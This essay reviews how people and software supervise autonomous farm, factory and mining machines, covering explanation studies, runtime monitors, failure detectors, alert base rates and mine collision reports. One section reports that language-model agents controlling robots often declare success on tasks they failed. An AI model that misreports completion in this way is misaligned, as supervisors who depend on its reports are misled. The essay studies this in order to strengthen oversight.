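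The software treats a result as typical if it falls within the narrowest range that contains a chosen share of past results. Suppose a harvesting robot took 40, 41, 43, 44 and 70 minutes to pick five similar rows, and the chosen share is 80%. The narrowest range that contains four of the five times is 40 to 44 minutes, so the 70-minute row is atypical. The software applies the same test to the number of tasks and the cost, which in this study depended on how much a person had to intervene. It classifies a run as typical only if all three results are typical.

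Formal rules then produce a correct but long-winded comparison, which the language model rewrites. The rewrites were shorter and easier to read, and an automatic similarity measure indicated that they kept the original meaning. The researchers did not test whether people understood them better. A similarity score may also miss a small but serious change, such as dropping "not" from "the bolt is not fully tightened". For safety-critical facts, it would be better to show the original statement next to the rewritten one.

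### Do people notice when an explanation is wrong?

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied how people respond when a machine explains a mistake. They showed recordings of simulated search missions in which drones explained their decisions, such as flying lower and slower because of mist. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one of five videos, while seven people with drone experience watched all five.

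In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Crowd workers who saw this video understood only 23% of what was happening on the mission, compared with 62.5% for those who saw a drone react correctly to mist. Five of the seven experts also believed the drone had found a person.

The researchers conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a drone's mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group that watched without explanations. People might have made the same mistake without them, especially since many who watched this video said they had trouble recognising objects in it. The study does show that most people missed the error even with both an explanation and a live picture.

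Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did include a group that saw no explanations, although their study did not involve robots. People who had finished high school judged whether a language model had correctly answered difficult science and mathematics questions. They could rarely work out the answer themselves, much like a supervisor who can't see the vine. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, or none. The table's figures for wrong answers are derived from the accuracy scores in the paper.

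| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer made people much more willing to accept correct answers and slightly more willing to accept wrong ones. This supports a milder version of their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Acceptance of wrong answers clearly fell only when people saw arguments both for and against the answer, and they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. The groups were small, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

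A harvesting robot could use the same idea when its confidence is low. If it reports "I think bunch 31 is ripe because of its colour, but it is in shade and I can see only half of it", the mention of the shade and the partial view gives the supervisor a reason to look.

### How long should an explanation be?

Longer explanations can make it harder to follow several machines. In two of the drone videos, two drones each reported an event at the same time. Of the crowd workers who saw short explanations, 64% understood both events and how the drones responded, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. Only about 16 people watched each video, so the difference is two or three people. But many participants complained that things happened too fast, and on average they could correctly report only about four details. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend limiting each explanation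 to four pieces of information.

A supervisor who asks a question has more time than someone watching drones search for a missing person, and can ask for more detail. A short first answer from the robot still makes sense, especially if other robots are waiting.

### Answers that come with evidence

A supervisor can check an answer more easily if it comes with the picture or log entry it is based on. *Learning to Live* (2026), from the robotics company AgiBot, describes a robot that provides this evidence with its answers. The robot recorded 24 hours of video in an office building in October 2026. Software then selected 1,296 images from the day and stored them with written descriptions and times.

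The researchers asked six questions, three times each, and the system scored 29.5 out of 30 points. When someone asked where he had left his jacket, it named a chair in the pantry, showed the image and gave the robot's position when the image was taken. When someone asked who owned two cups, it named the owner of the green one, because the robot had seen that person bring it into the meeting. The black cup was on the table before anyone arrived, so the system answered that it could not identify its owner.

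A second system used the same language model and written memory but had different tools for searching that memory. It scored 28.5 and in one attempt said the black cup belonged to someone. A third system had the video but no written memory, and scored 24. The first system was also faster, averaging 81 seconds per answer, compared with about nine minutes for the second and 16 minutes for the third.

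The results are impressive, but six questions are too few to show how often the system would be wrong over a season. The researchers also built the memory after the recording had ended, so the robot was not answering questions while it worked. When a robot has stopped, 81 seconds is a long wait, and a supervisor could read a short list of recent events much faster. Questions like these are more useful for investigating events from hours earlier.

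Evidence also helps only if people look at it. When a single drone reported something, more than 80% of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's crowd workers said they had checked the video or wanted to. When two drones did so at once, only about 20% said they had looked at both videos. The detailed explanations already included the relevant images so that people would not have to search for them. A vineyard system could do the same by showing the photograph of bunch 31 next to the words "ripeness unclear".

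That photograph would let the supervisor correct the robot about bunch 31, but it wouldn't reveal any unripe bunches the robot had cut with high confidence. To find those, the supervisor could ask for photographs of ten randomly chosen bunches from the row and judge their ripeness before seeing the robot's decisions.

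## Can software check progress independently of the robot's own account?

Software can check much of a robot's work without relying on the robot's own report, and some of the simplest checks are the most dependable. A clock can be used to detect a stalled robot, a scale to detect a dropped bunch, and written rules to detect steps done in the wrong order. Models that judge video are more flexible, but the best one in a recent test across 14 datasets misjudged about one attempt in four. No check can detect an error that also affects the data the check uses.

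An execution monitor is software that compares what a robot does with what its plan or rules require. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this check as needing both evidence of what happened and a separate specification of what should have happened. For a harvesting robot, the evidence might be the change in its box's weight, and the specification might be that a ripe bunch adds 300–600 grams.

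### How often do robots wrongly report success?

A robot's software often marks a step as done when the command finishes. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) points out that this shows only that the robot carried out the command, not that the intended change happened.

When a language model controls the robot, the model also decides when the job is finished, and it is often wrong. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), AI agents controlled robot arms in 30 tasks and declared the task complete in 71–82% of failed attempts, depending on the setup. In *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrongly claimed success on 24% of attempted subtasks with GPT-6 Astra and 39% with Claude Opus 5. These percentages are lower partly because they are shares of all attempted subtasks, including the successful ones.

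*CodeActionBench* (2026) reports false claims of success in 15% of failed attempts for a system using Astra, and in 34% and 27% for two systems using Claude Opus. Many attempts ran out of time or budget before the agent gave a verdict. Among failed attempts that ended with a verdict, the shares were about 18%, 48% and 48%.

Agents can also fail to detect that they have finished. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached the goal in 399 test episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around. A supervisor relying on its reports would think those 201 tasks were unfinished.

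Many farm and factory robots run fixed programs, so these rates do not apply to them directly. But the experiments show that an outside check is useful. In the study by Bai and colleagues, a fresh judge looking at the same final images caught 70–81% of the false claims.

### Time limits

The simplest check compares how long a step takes with how long it should take. If a harvesting robot normally needs 20 seconds to cut and box a bunch, a 60-second limit would catch a jammed gripper or a robot that keeps photographing the same bunch through a dirty lens. The check needs only a clock, so it works even if the robot's camera fails.

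*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) adds time limits to the behaviour trees of a four-legged inspection robot. A language model chooses the robot's next action, such as driving to a viewpoint, and a fixed tree carries it out. At every tick, the tree checks how long the action has taken, whether anyone has cancelled it and whether other conditions still hold. If a check fails, the tree stops the action without input from the model, which cannot switch the checks off.

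In nine tests with the robot moving, the software took a median of 19 milliseconds to command a stop. After interruptions and timeouts, the model took more than three seconds to choose its next action, so a robot that waited for the model's decision would have kept moving much longer.

Time limits catch most failures in jobs where failing usually means getting stuck. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) includes recordings of a robot moving items between bins, and 61 of the 67 failures in that set were timeouts. A minimum time can also help, because a robot that finishes a row in half the usual time may have skipped some of it.

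But a robot that picks unripe grapes at its normal pace will stay within both limits. Hübel and colleagues also simulated faults that can't be detected by timing, such as a robot that reports arriving at a viewpoint but is in the wrong place. With these and other faults, one version of their system completed 57% of its tasks, compared with 63% without them.

### Comparing expected effects with sensed ones

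A planning model includes the changes each action should cause, so software can check whether they happened. Steinbauer-Wagner, Fürbaß and De Bortoli, in *A Hierarchical Monitoring and Diagnosis System for Autonomous Robots*, describe a system that does this with behaviour trees. Its top layer plans the work, its middle layer turns each planned action into a behaviour tree, and its bottom layer moves the robot. When a tree succeeds, the top layer adds the action's expected effects to its store of facts.

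The researchers warn that a reported success may be wrong, because the lower layers have information about only a small part of the job. The higher layers therefore have to check the results against other observations.

Suppose the harvesting robot reports that bunch 12 is in its box, but the scale under the box shows no change. The software would look for a different history that fits both the earlier facts and the scale reading. It can replace an action with a faulty version ("the gripper dropped the bunch") or add an unplanned event ("a worker took a bunch out"). If it finds a history that fits, it corrects its stored facts so the error does not spread to the rest of the plan.

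This is more useful to a supervisor than a bare alarm, because it suggests which part of the record is wrong. However, several histories may fit, and the search needs a lot of computing power. Engineers also have to describe every fault and outside event in advance. A stuck scale would lead to the wrong diagnosis if nobody had included that fault.

Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues used a version of the system in the RoboCup Logistics League, a robot competition based on factory production. They say it prevented permanent halts but sometimes threw away products the robots could have saved, because the layers did not share their diagnoses well enough. They give no detection or false-alarm rates.

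### Checking rules while the robot works

Some mistakes involve the order or timing of several actions, so checking each action separately will not reveal them. Runtime verification checks a record of the robot's behaviour against formal rules, often written in temporal logic (a formal language for describing order and time). This check can run during the work or afterwards, according to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024). It covers only what the robot did, so a shift without violations does not prove that the software is correct.

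At any moment, a rule can be satisfied, violated or undecided. The form of the rule determines which verdicts are possible before the job ends, as these vineyard examples show.

| Rule | Can software confirm it during the job? | Can software detect a violation during the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Never cut while a person is within two metres | No | Yes, immediately |
| Empty the box at least once | Yes, when it happens | No |
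| After every full box, eventually call the support robot | No | No |
| After every full box, call the support robot within a minute | No | Yes, after a minute |

The third rule is nearly useless for monitoring. The robot could still make the call later, however long it has waited, so the verdict stays undecided until the job is over. Adding a deadline fixes this.

A verdict can also be undecided because the monitor cannot see enough. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) defines three verdicts for a monitor with a partial view of a robot's software. The verdict is "pass" only if the monitor has confirmed everything the rules require and ruled out everything they forbid. It is "fail" if something required is definitely missing or something forbidden is definitely present. Otherwise it is "unknown". A supervisor's screen should show "unknown" separately from "pass",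 because a green light for both would hide that nobody has checked.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, used rules to block actions as well as to detect violations. Their simulated robot has wheels and an arm, controlled by separate programs that don't know what the other is doing. The monitor sits between the requests and these programs, and enforces three rules:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is folded or in a safe carrying position.
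- The arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving.
- The gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

In one test, the robot was carrying a box and was two metres into a five-metre drive when it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it rejected the request and kept driving. The tests covered only two conflicting requests, so they show that the method works but not how reliable it is.

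In a separate speed test, the monitor added roughly 5–17 milliseconds to each action, which would hardly matter for a cut that takes several seconds. The test used a rule that was always true, so complicated rules would take longer to check.

Rule checking still depends on the robot's data. For instance, the navigation program tells the monitor that the robot is driving. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives another example, a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule requires the rover to send a warning if it finds a cut in a barrel. If its camera software misses the cut, the rule does not apply, so the rover can fail to send a warning without breaking it.

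### Detecting unusual sensor patterns

A robot working between rows of corn can fail in more ways than anyone can write rules for, so learned detectors use recordings of earlier work to recognise the signs of a failure.

*Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes PAAD, a detector trained to predict failures in TerraSentia, a small robot that drives under the crop canopy. A failure is any state in which the robot cannot continue without a person's help. PAAD combines the camera image, a laser scan and the robot's planned path to estimate the chance of failure at each of the next ten points, which cover about 1.8 metres. At the robot's usual speed of 0.6 metres per second, this gives roughly three seconds' warning.

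The data came from 4.1 km of driving in cornfields in autumn 2020. The researchers trained PAAD on 29,292 samples, 2,258 of which contained a failure, and tested it on 6,869 samples from other days. PAAD scored 0.65 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are correct. Three older methods scored between 0.54 and 0.57.

The researchers also replayed recordings from another 1.3 km of driving in which people had stepped in 11 times. An alert required three high scores in a row, to filter out momentary noise.

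| Detector | Ordinary field: failures caught | Ordinary field: false alerts | Weedy field: failures caught | Weedy field: false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple laser rule (view mostly blocked) | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | more than 40 |
| Camera and planned actions | 3 of 3 | 20 | 8 of 8 | more than 40 |
| Camera, laser and planned actions | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

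PAAD was clearly the most useful method, although one of the others caught every failure. Still, more than half of PAAD's alerts in the weedy field were false. At 0.6 metres per second, the robot would cover that 550-metre stretch in about 15 minutes, so a supervisor would get a false alert every two minutes. The detection rates are also very uncertain because there were only 11 failures in total.

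PAAD cannot avoid false alerts when leaves cover both the camera and the laser. In *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*, Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a new version a memory of recent sensor readings. If the row was clear a moment ago, a leaf across both sensors no longer triggers an alert, but the predicted risk rises if the blockage continues. On almost the same data, the F1 score averaged over five training runs rose modestly, from 0.60 to 0.64.

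Other detectors also try to identify the cause of a failure. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (2020), an earlier study with TerraSentia, sorts failures by their likely cause. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the robot's next state and compares the prediction with what a camera observes. It also estimates physical properties such as motor strength, so it can indicate the source of a fault.

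PAAD monitors only whether the robot can keep driving along its row, so it could not detect a robot that drives correctly but records the wrong data about the plants.

### Can a model tell from video whether a task failed?

A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, can be used to check from a recording whether the robot did what it was told. This approach is attractive for farms where the work keeps changing, because nobody has to write a rule or train a new detector for each job.

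Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 such models on 2,197 attempts by robot arms, taken from 14 public datasets. Three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or edited. The researchers scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly. Guessing would score 0.50. The table shows six of the models.

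| Model | Type | Average score | Assembly with close contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The models did well when they could judge the result from which object had moved, and badly when the result depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. This suggests they would be better at checking whether a harvested bunch of grapes is in the box than whether a bolt is tight, since a loose bolt and a tight one can look the same.

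Even so, Gemma wrongly answered that a robot had succeeded in one recording where its gripper never closed on the grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be between the gripper's jaws, but Gemma also received two other views that showed them still on the table. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The researchers read many of Gemma's explanations and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. Longer reasoning did not seem to help, since its wrong answers came with longer explanations than its right ones.

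The test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so 0.77 is probably not the best that current models can do.

Training a model specifically to detect failures did not make it more reliable in general. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) created training examples by altering recordings of successful work. Their detector scored 0.85 and 0.74 on two datasets from the same project. On the other 11, it averaged 0.60, below the 0.64 of the general model it was based on.

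A high published accuracy can also be misleading. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy, but almost 80% of their test recordings showed failures. A model that answered "failure" every time would have scored nearly as well, and on a balanced set of successes and failures, RoboFAC-7B answered "failure" almost every time. A farm considering such a detector should ask how many failures it catches and how many good steps it wrongly flags, preferably in tests on the farm's own crop.

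Cropping the image to the relevant part helps a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini first find that part and then judge it alone, its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgments but introduced errors in 160 others.

### Can a model tell how far a task has got?

Estimating progress is harder than judging a finished attempt, because the model has to work out which stage the robot has reached. Researchers have tried several approaches:

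- *PROGRESSLM* (2026) gives a model a demonstration of the task and one picture from a later attempt, and asks for a progress score.
- *SOLE-R1* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a model the previous and current images with its last estimate, and warns that progress can go down as well as up.
- *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (2026) has a model keep a list of finished and remaining steps, which it updates with each new piece of video.

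The list would probably suit a supervisor best because, unlike a percentage, it would let them see which step the model had got wrong.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why progress estimates go wrong. Some methods learn progress from elapsed time, so their estimates can rise during a long delay. Different stages can also look alike. An empty gripper in front of a vine might be about to pick its first bunch or might have just picked its last. If a model gives equal weight to 10% and 90% and averages them, it produces an estimate of 50%, which is wrong in either case.

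The REMORA estimator keeps a memory of earlier images and selects the likely value closest to its previous estimate. If that estimate was 85%, it would select 90% over 10%. This prevents sudden jumps, but it could also make an early mistake persist.

To train and test it, the researchers collected 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles, about 15.7 hours in total. People marked the stages and the mistakes, such as dropped objects. In the resulting progress scores, progress falls during a mistake as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero. For example, if progress was rising by one percentage point a second and had reached 40%, a five-second mistake would bring it down to 35%. This convention is convenient, but the drop reflects how long the mistake lasted, not how much work the robot has to repeat.

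REMORA estimated progress more accurately than SARM, an earlier method, on both tasks. But every recording ended in success, and the parcel recordings contain only about 15 seconds of marked mistakes. The results therefore show little about how well REMORA would estimate the progress of a robot that never recovers from a mistake.

*HELP* (2026) introduces a test that measures several skills separately, including whether a model recognises that a task is nearly complete and whether it can tell improvement from stagnation and regression. These skills may matter more to a supervisor than the exact percentage, because it makes little difference whether a row is 62% or 66% done, but a robot that has started undoing its work needs attention.

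### Why most alerts can be false

Even a detector much better than today's video judges can produce mostly false alerts, because failures are rare. Suppose a robot carries out 1,000 steps in a shift and five fail. A detector that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good steps would produce about 50 false alerts and four or five correct ones.

- **Real alerts:** 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- **False alerts:** 995 × 0.05 = 49.75
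- **Share of alerts that are real:** 4.5 ÷ 54.25 = 8.3%

The supervisor would get about 54 alerts and find nothing wrong in 11 out of 12. If each took a minute to check, the alerts would take almost an hour.

This detector would have a balanced accuracy of 0.925. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77 that was equally good at recognising successes and failures would do far worse, giving about 229 false alerts and fewer than four correct ones. A model that leans towards judging tasks successful would give fewer false alerts but miss more failures.

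Catching more failures would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. Even if the first detector caught all five failures, only 9% of its alerts would be real. Reducing false alerts helps much more. For half of its alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.45% of good steps, or one in 220.

Not every flag needs to interrupt the human monitor. The robot could first weigh its box again, and the software could save minor flags for a list at the end of the row.

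### When is a check truly independent?

Alerting the supervisor only when two detectors both flag a step can remove most false alerts, provided the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose each detector has the error rates in the example. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will catch about four of the five failures and give only 2.5 false alerts, so 62% of alerts will be real. If shadows cause both detectors to wrongly flag the same steps, there could still be 50 false alerts.

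Using a different model with the same camera gives only partial independence, because neither model can use information missing from the picture. The models tested by Navasardyan and colleagues mostly failed on different recordings, yet a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. On close-contact assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

A separate sensor, such as a torque sensor for a bolt or a scale for a dropped bunch, can supply that information. Some of the datasets included force or sound recordings, but the test did not use them, so its results do not show how much they would have helped.

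The expected result also has to come from a source other than the rule the robot follows. If that rule mistranslates the original instruction, a second camera and a second model that check the robot against it cannot reveal the mistake.

Each check is therefore worth examining for any single fault that could make both it and the robot wrong. Afternoon light, for example, might mislead both the robot's camera and a second camera beside it about ripeness, so the second camera would add little. Measuring the sugar in a few grapes would be a much better test, even if somebody did it only once per row.

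### Which errors still need a person's eye?

People are most needed when the robot's instructions are wrong, because software can only compare the work with the instructions it has. A robot may follow its plan perfectly and still pick a row that the farmer promised to another buyer. A person also has to make judgements about standards, such as whether slightly damaged grapes are good enough to sell.

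A person needs to check physical contact where no suitable sensor exists. A worker can feel whether a clamp is loose or whether a knife has left a piece of meat attached. People should also handle "unknown" verdicts and faults that the checks' designers did not anticipate.

A supervisor who looks only at flagged steps will never find the failures that the detector missed, so random checks are still necessary. A random sample of ten bunches will usually reveal a widespread problem. If the robot is misjudging one bunch in five, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one misjudged bunch. But if only one step in 200 fails, the chance of catching a failure in a sample of ten is just 5%, so a clean sample is only weak evidence that there are no rare failures.

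## What has happened where supervised machines are at work?

Driverless farm machines usually work with someone in the field or on call, and few figures have been published on how well this works. Mines offer better evidence because regulators investigate accidents there and publish their findings. In several of the cases they investigated, the machines worked as designed, but people did not know where a machine was, what it would do next or why it had stopped.

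### A vineyard treated at night

In April 2026, the wine producer Bonterra Organic Estates announced a pilot with six driverless robots on 200 acres (81 hectares) of organic vineyard outside Hopland, California. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the robots drive along the rows after dark and shine ultraviolet light on the vines, which damages the DNA of powdery mildew and botrytis, two fungal diseases. Each robot weighs about 900 pounds (410 kg), roughly a tenth as much as a tractor with a spray rig. A person in the field controls them, but it is unclear from the article whether one person looks after all six at once.

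Light leaves no residue, so a vine that the robots missed will probably look like its neighbours until disease appears. Someone checking the rows the next morning therefore has to rely on a record of where each robot drove with its lamps on.

Bonterra's pilot has produced no public safety data so far. The county's agricultural commissioner does not register or inspect such machines and can identify no other local deployment with confidence. A former representative of California's grape growers says farms can't legally collect the safety data that labour unions have asked for, because state rules require an operator at the controls.

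### One supervisor for several orchard tractors

Nunoo summarises trials by Moorehead and colleagues (2012) of a system in which one person supervises several tractors that mow and spray orchards. They reported 30% higher productivity than with drivers, which they attributed partly to better routes, a steady pace and no breaks.

Each of these factors would raise a single tractor's output, even if its supervisor had no other tractors to watch. The 30% is therefore weak evidence of how many tractors one person can handle, or how much of the supervisor's day the tractors take up.

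A trial of a system designed for several tractors may also involve only one. *Florida Orchard Deploys Autonomous Tractor For Precision Agriculture Research*, a case study by the radio supplier FreeWave Technologies, describes what appears to be the same project, in a large citrus grove, when the researchers were still testing a single vehicle.

### Who answers the alert?

Companies that sell or run driverless tractors answer this question differently. Most of the details come from the companies themselves or from trade magazines reporting what they said.

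DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (2026) describes a Kentucky farmer named Pottinger who receives alerts on an iPad about both the tractor and the planting. If there is a problem, he decides whether he can fix it remotely, whether planting can continue, or whether to send the tractor to an agreed spot where somebody can look at it. He and his two employees also expect to check on the planter in person, depending on where it is working.

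Phone alerts work only if someone is awake to answer them. John Deere's *3 Benefits of Autonomous Tractors* quotes a customer whose tractor finished an entire field while she slept. If the tractor had stopped at midnight, it might have stayed there until morning.

The supervisor may also be driving another machine. With PTx's OutRun system, a combine driver or farm manager plans and controls the paths of a driverless tractor from an iPad, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Ties between Canadian startup, Nebraska U lead to new tech facility*. The combine driver can see the tractor when it comes to collect grain, but has less attention to spare for it at other times.

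Other farms leave most of the watching to the supplier. Robotics & Automation News' *Carbon Robotics launches ‘breakthrough’ tractor solution with real-time remote supervision* reports that the company's operators monitor its customers' tractors and intervene when necessary. The farmer gets an app with a satellite map showing the tractor moving through the field. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* adds that farmers can also monitor the job, such as ploughing or mowing, if they install a camera on the attached equipment. Without that camera, a farmer could see that the tractor had crossed the whole field but might not notice that the plough had been blocked for half of it.

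Sabanto, which supplied the system on the Kentucky farm, has advertised an entry-level job called "virtual field operator". Fleet Maintenance's *Autonomous tractors usher in new operators, technicians* describes these operators as overseeing equipment remotely and talking to farm managers every day. These conversations matter because a new employee working remotely may not know which corner of a field floods, or recognise poor planting on a screen.

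Companies tend to be vague about how many machines each person supervises. Precision Farming Dealer's *US Sugar Launches Largest Deployment of Autonomous Tractors in Sugar Industry* describes five driverless tractors in Florida that work up to 24 hours a day. A single operator at a command station oversees "multiple vehicles", which means five at most. Monarch Tractor also promises, in *Remote Monitoring of Field Operations*, that one person can monitor several tractors, using live video and data on each tractor's location and attached equipment. In November 2025, Monarch gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers in California, and The Mendocino Voice describes the company as having collapsed. A farm that depends on a supplier's software or staff for supervision needs a plan in case it loses them.

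### Control rooms in mines

The numbers from mining are firmer. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study funded by the US government, reports that by 2022, 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were carrying ore and waste rock at surface mines worldwide, 706 of them in Australia. People supervise the trucks from control rooms, sometimes in a distant city. The table combines figures from this study with some from *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024).

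| Machine | Machines per person | What the person does for each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Underground loader | 3 | Fills every bucket by remote control |
| Semi-autonomous bulldozer | Up to 4 | Sets up each job and drives the first pass remotely |
| Haul truck | About 25 | Plans its work and deals with problems |

People oversee far more machines when each needs less hands-on help, as the fan-out formula suggests. The figure for loaders comes from a mine where one person could control four, but crews found this too tiring and settled on three.

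The average of 25 trucks comes from an interview with one controller, who called the work "relentless". Another researcher, quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, often saw controllers work up to six hours without a break, and sometimes a whole shift, because nobody could replace them. Controllers also had to write reports on events that the software had already recorded. These conditions are almost the opposite of the quiet watch that Mackworth studied, and they leave little time to notice a truck that has not raised an alarm.

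The loader crews also had trouble with alerts. Operators had to acknowledge every fault message, including many that only an engineer would need. At least once, an operator used to these messages failed to react to a critical one, so the designers cut the number of alarms. The crews also turned off the sound from the loaders' microphones because the noise bothered them more than the information helped. Farm operators often detect faults by ear, but this suggests that a remote supervisor might not want to listen to a machine all day.

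### The dozer at the side of the screen

On 27 May 2019, a driverless bulldozer reversed into a 120-tonne excavator with a man in its cab at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes in unusual detail what the supervisor could see.

A trainee was supervising three dozers from a trailer, under the instruction of an experienced operator. Each dozer pushed earth along its own lane, then reversed to start again. The screen showed four camera views of the dozer the trainee had selected, and a small side panel showed two views of each of the others. To check the supervisor's attention, the system kept a dozer from continuing after 12 passes without input until the operator reconnected to it.

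At about 1.40 pm, one dozer stopped and the operator switched to it to find the fault. Meanwhile, another dozer finished a push and began reversing towards the excavator, which had just moved into its lane. The reversing dozer was working normally and appeared only in the side panel.

Neither of the mine's two tracking systems showed the excavator. The excavator lacked one, and a damaged sensor had disabled the other. The mine also had cameras that gave an overview of the area, but nobody had reset them that day, and their pictures shared a screen with other software.

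The excavator operator did not know where the dozers were either. After lunch, he had talked about the afternoon's work with the trainee and the trainer, but they did not discuss where each dozer was. He believed all three dozers had moved to the southern end. A bank of earth should have marked the edge of the active lane, but it was missing at that point, and excavated soil blocked his view.

The dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways and kept trying to reach its programmed position. It stopped after about 14 seconds, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The NSW Resources Regulator's first notice, *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), adds that the excavator operator tried to radio for help but could not get through, and had no other way to stop the dozer. He was not injured.

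The supervisor helped the machine that had stopped, as a supervisor by exception should. But the dozer that needed attention had no fault to report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it understandable that the operator did not foresee the collision, because the way the screen presented information made it hard to keep track of all three machines.

The mine has since given the dozers and the excavator a shared tracking system. It sounds an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops the dozer at 20 metres. At about 7 km/h, the dozer's speed, a dozer would cover those five metres in under three seconds, so the protection comes from the automatic stop rather than the supervisor. Everyone who enters the area also carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 metres, and the overview camera has its own screen. The mine had considered collision avoidance before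 the accident but decided it was not reasonably practicable.

### When the plan is on a screen

The person who needs to know a machine's future path can also miss it on a display. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-time collision in Western Australia between a driverless haul truck and a water cart, a vehicle that wets the roads to keep dust down. A control-room operator had sent the truck around a loop so that it could stop beneath an excavator. The loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the junction on the ground.

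The water cart had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but the cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. The cart's driver had minor injuries.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe other drivers in Western Australia who got into trouble while using such screens. One could not find a truck's path on the display and was zooming out when the truck turned towards the driver. Another was looking at a screen between the front seats and lost track of the junction ahead. In a moving vehicle, a spoken warning such as "truck turning right" might work better than a map.

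People on the ground sometimes catch errors that can't be seen from the control room. In a 2018 case that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, an autonomous drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill. The boundary in the control system was wrong, so the drill had probably looked correctly placed on the map, but the workers could check its position against the cones.

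### Do the figures record who was watching?

Mining companies report that driverless trucks have far fewer collisions and near misses than trucks with drivers. Rio Tinto's figures, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce, show 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at autonomous sites and 2.76 at sites with drivers. The sites may differ in other ways, since most of the autonomous ones are in Australia.

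The gap looks much smaller when researchers count every kind of incident. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, examined 998 incidents at one mine in Western Australia. Trucks with drivers averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks averaged 866, about a tenth fewer.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick report a much larger improvement, citing what seems to be the same study. They say the mine's incident rate fell by more than 90%, from 590 to 51 per million hours. This figure compares the start and end of a four-year period, so it could include the effect of other safety improvements. Both averages in the study's own summary are higher than 590, so the two sets of figures must count different things. The direct comparison between types of truck is probably the better guide to the effect of removing the driver.

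The most common hazard also changed, from the driver's awareness in trucks with drivers to the condition of the road in driverless trucks. A driver can see that a road is wet and slow down, but a driverless truck depends on somebody to set a lower speed limit in the control system. A controller in another city needs someone at the mine to report the rain. In March 2019, two driverless trucks travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h lost traction and collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine. According to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*, nobody was hurt.

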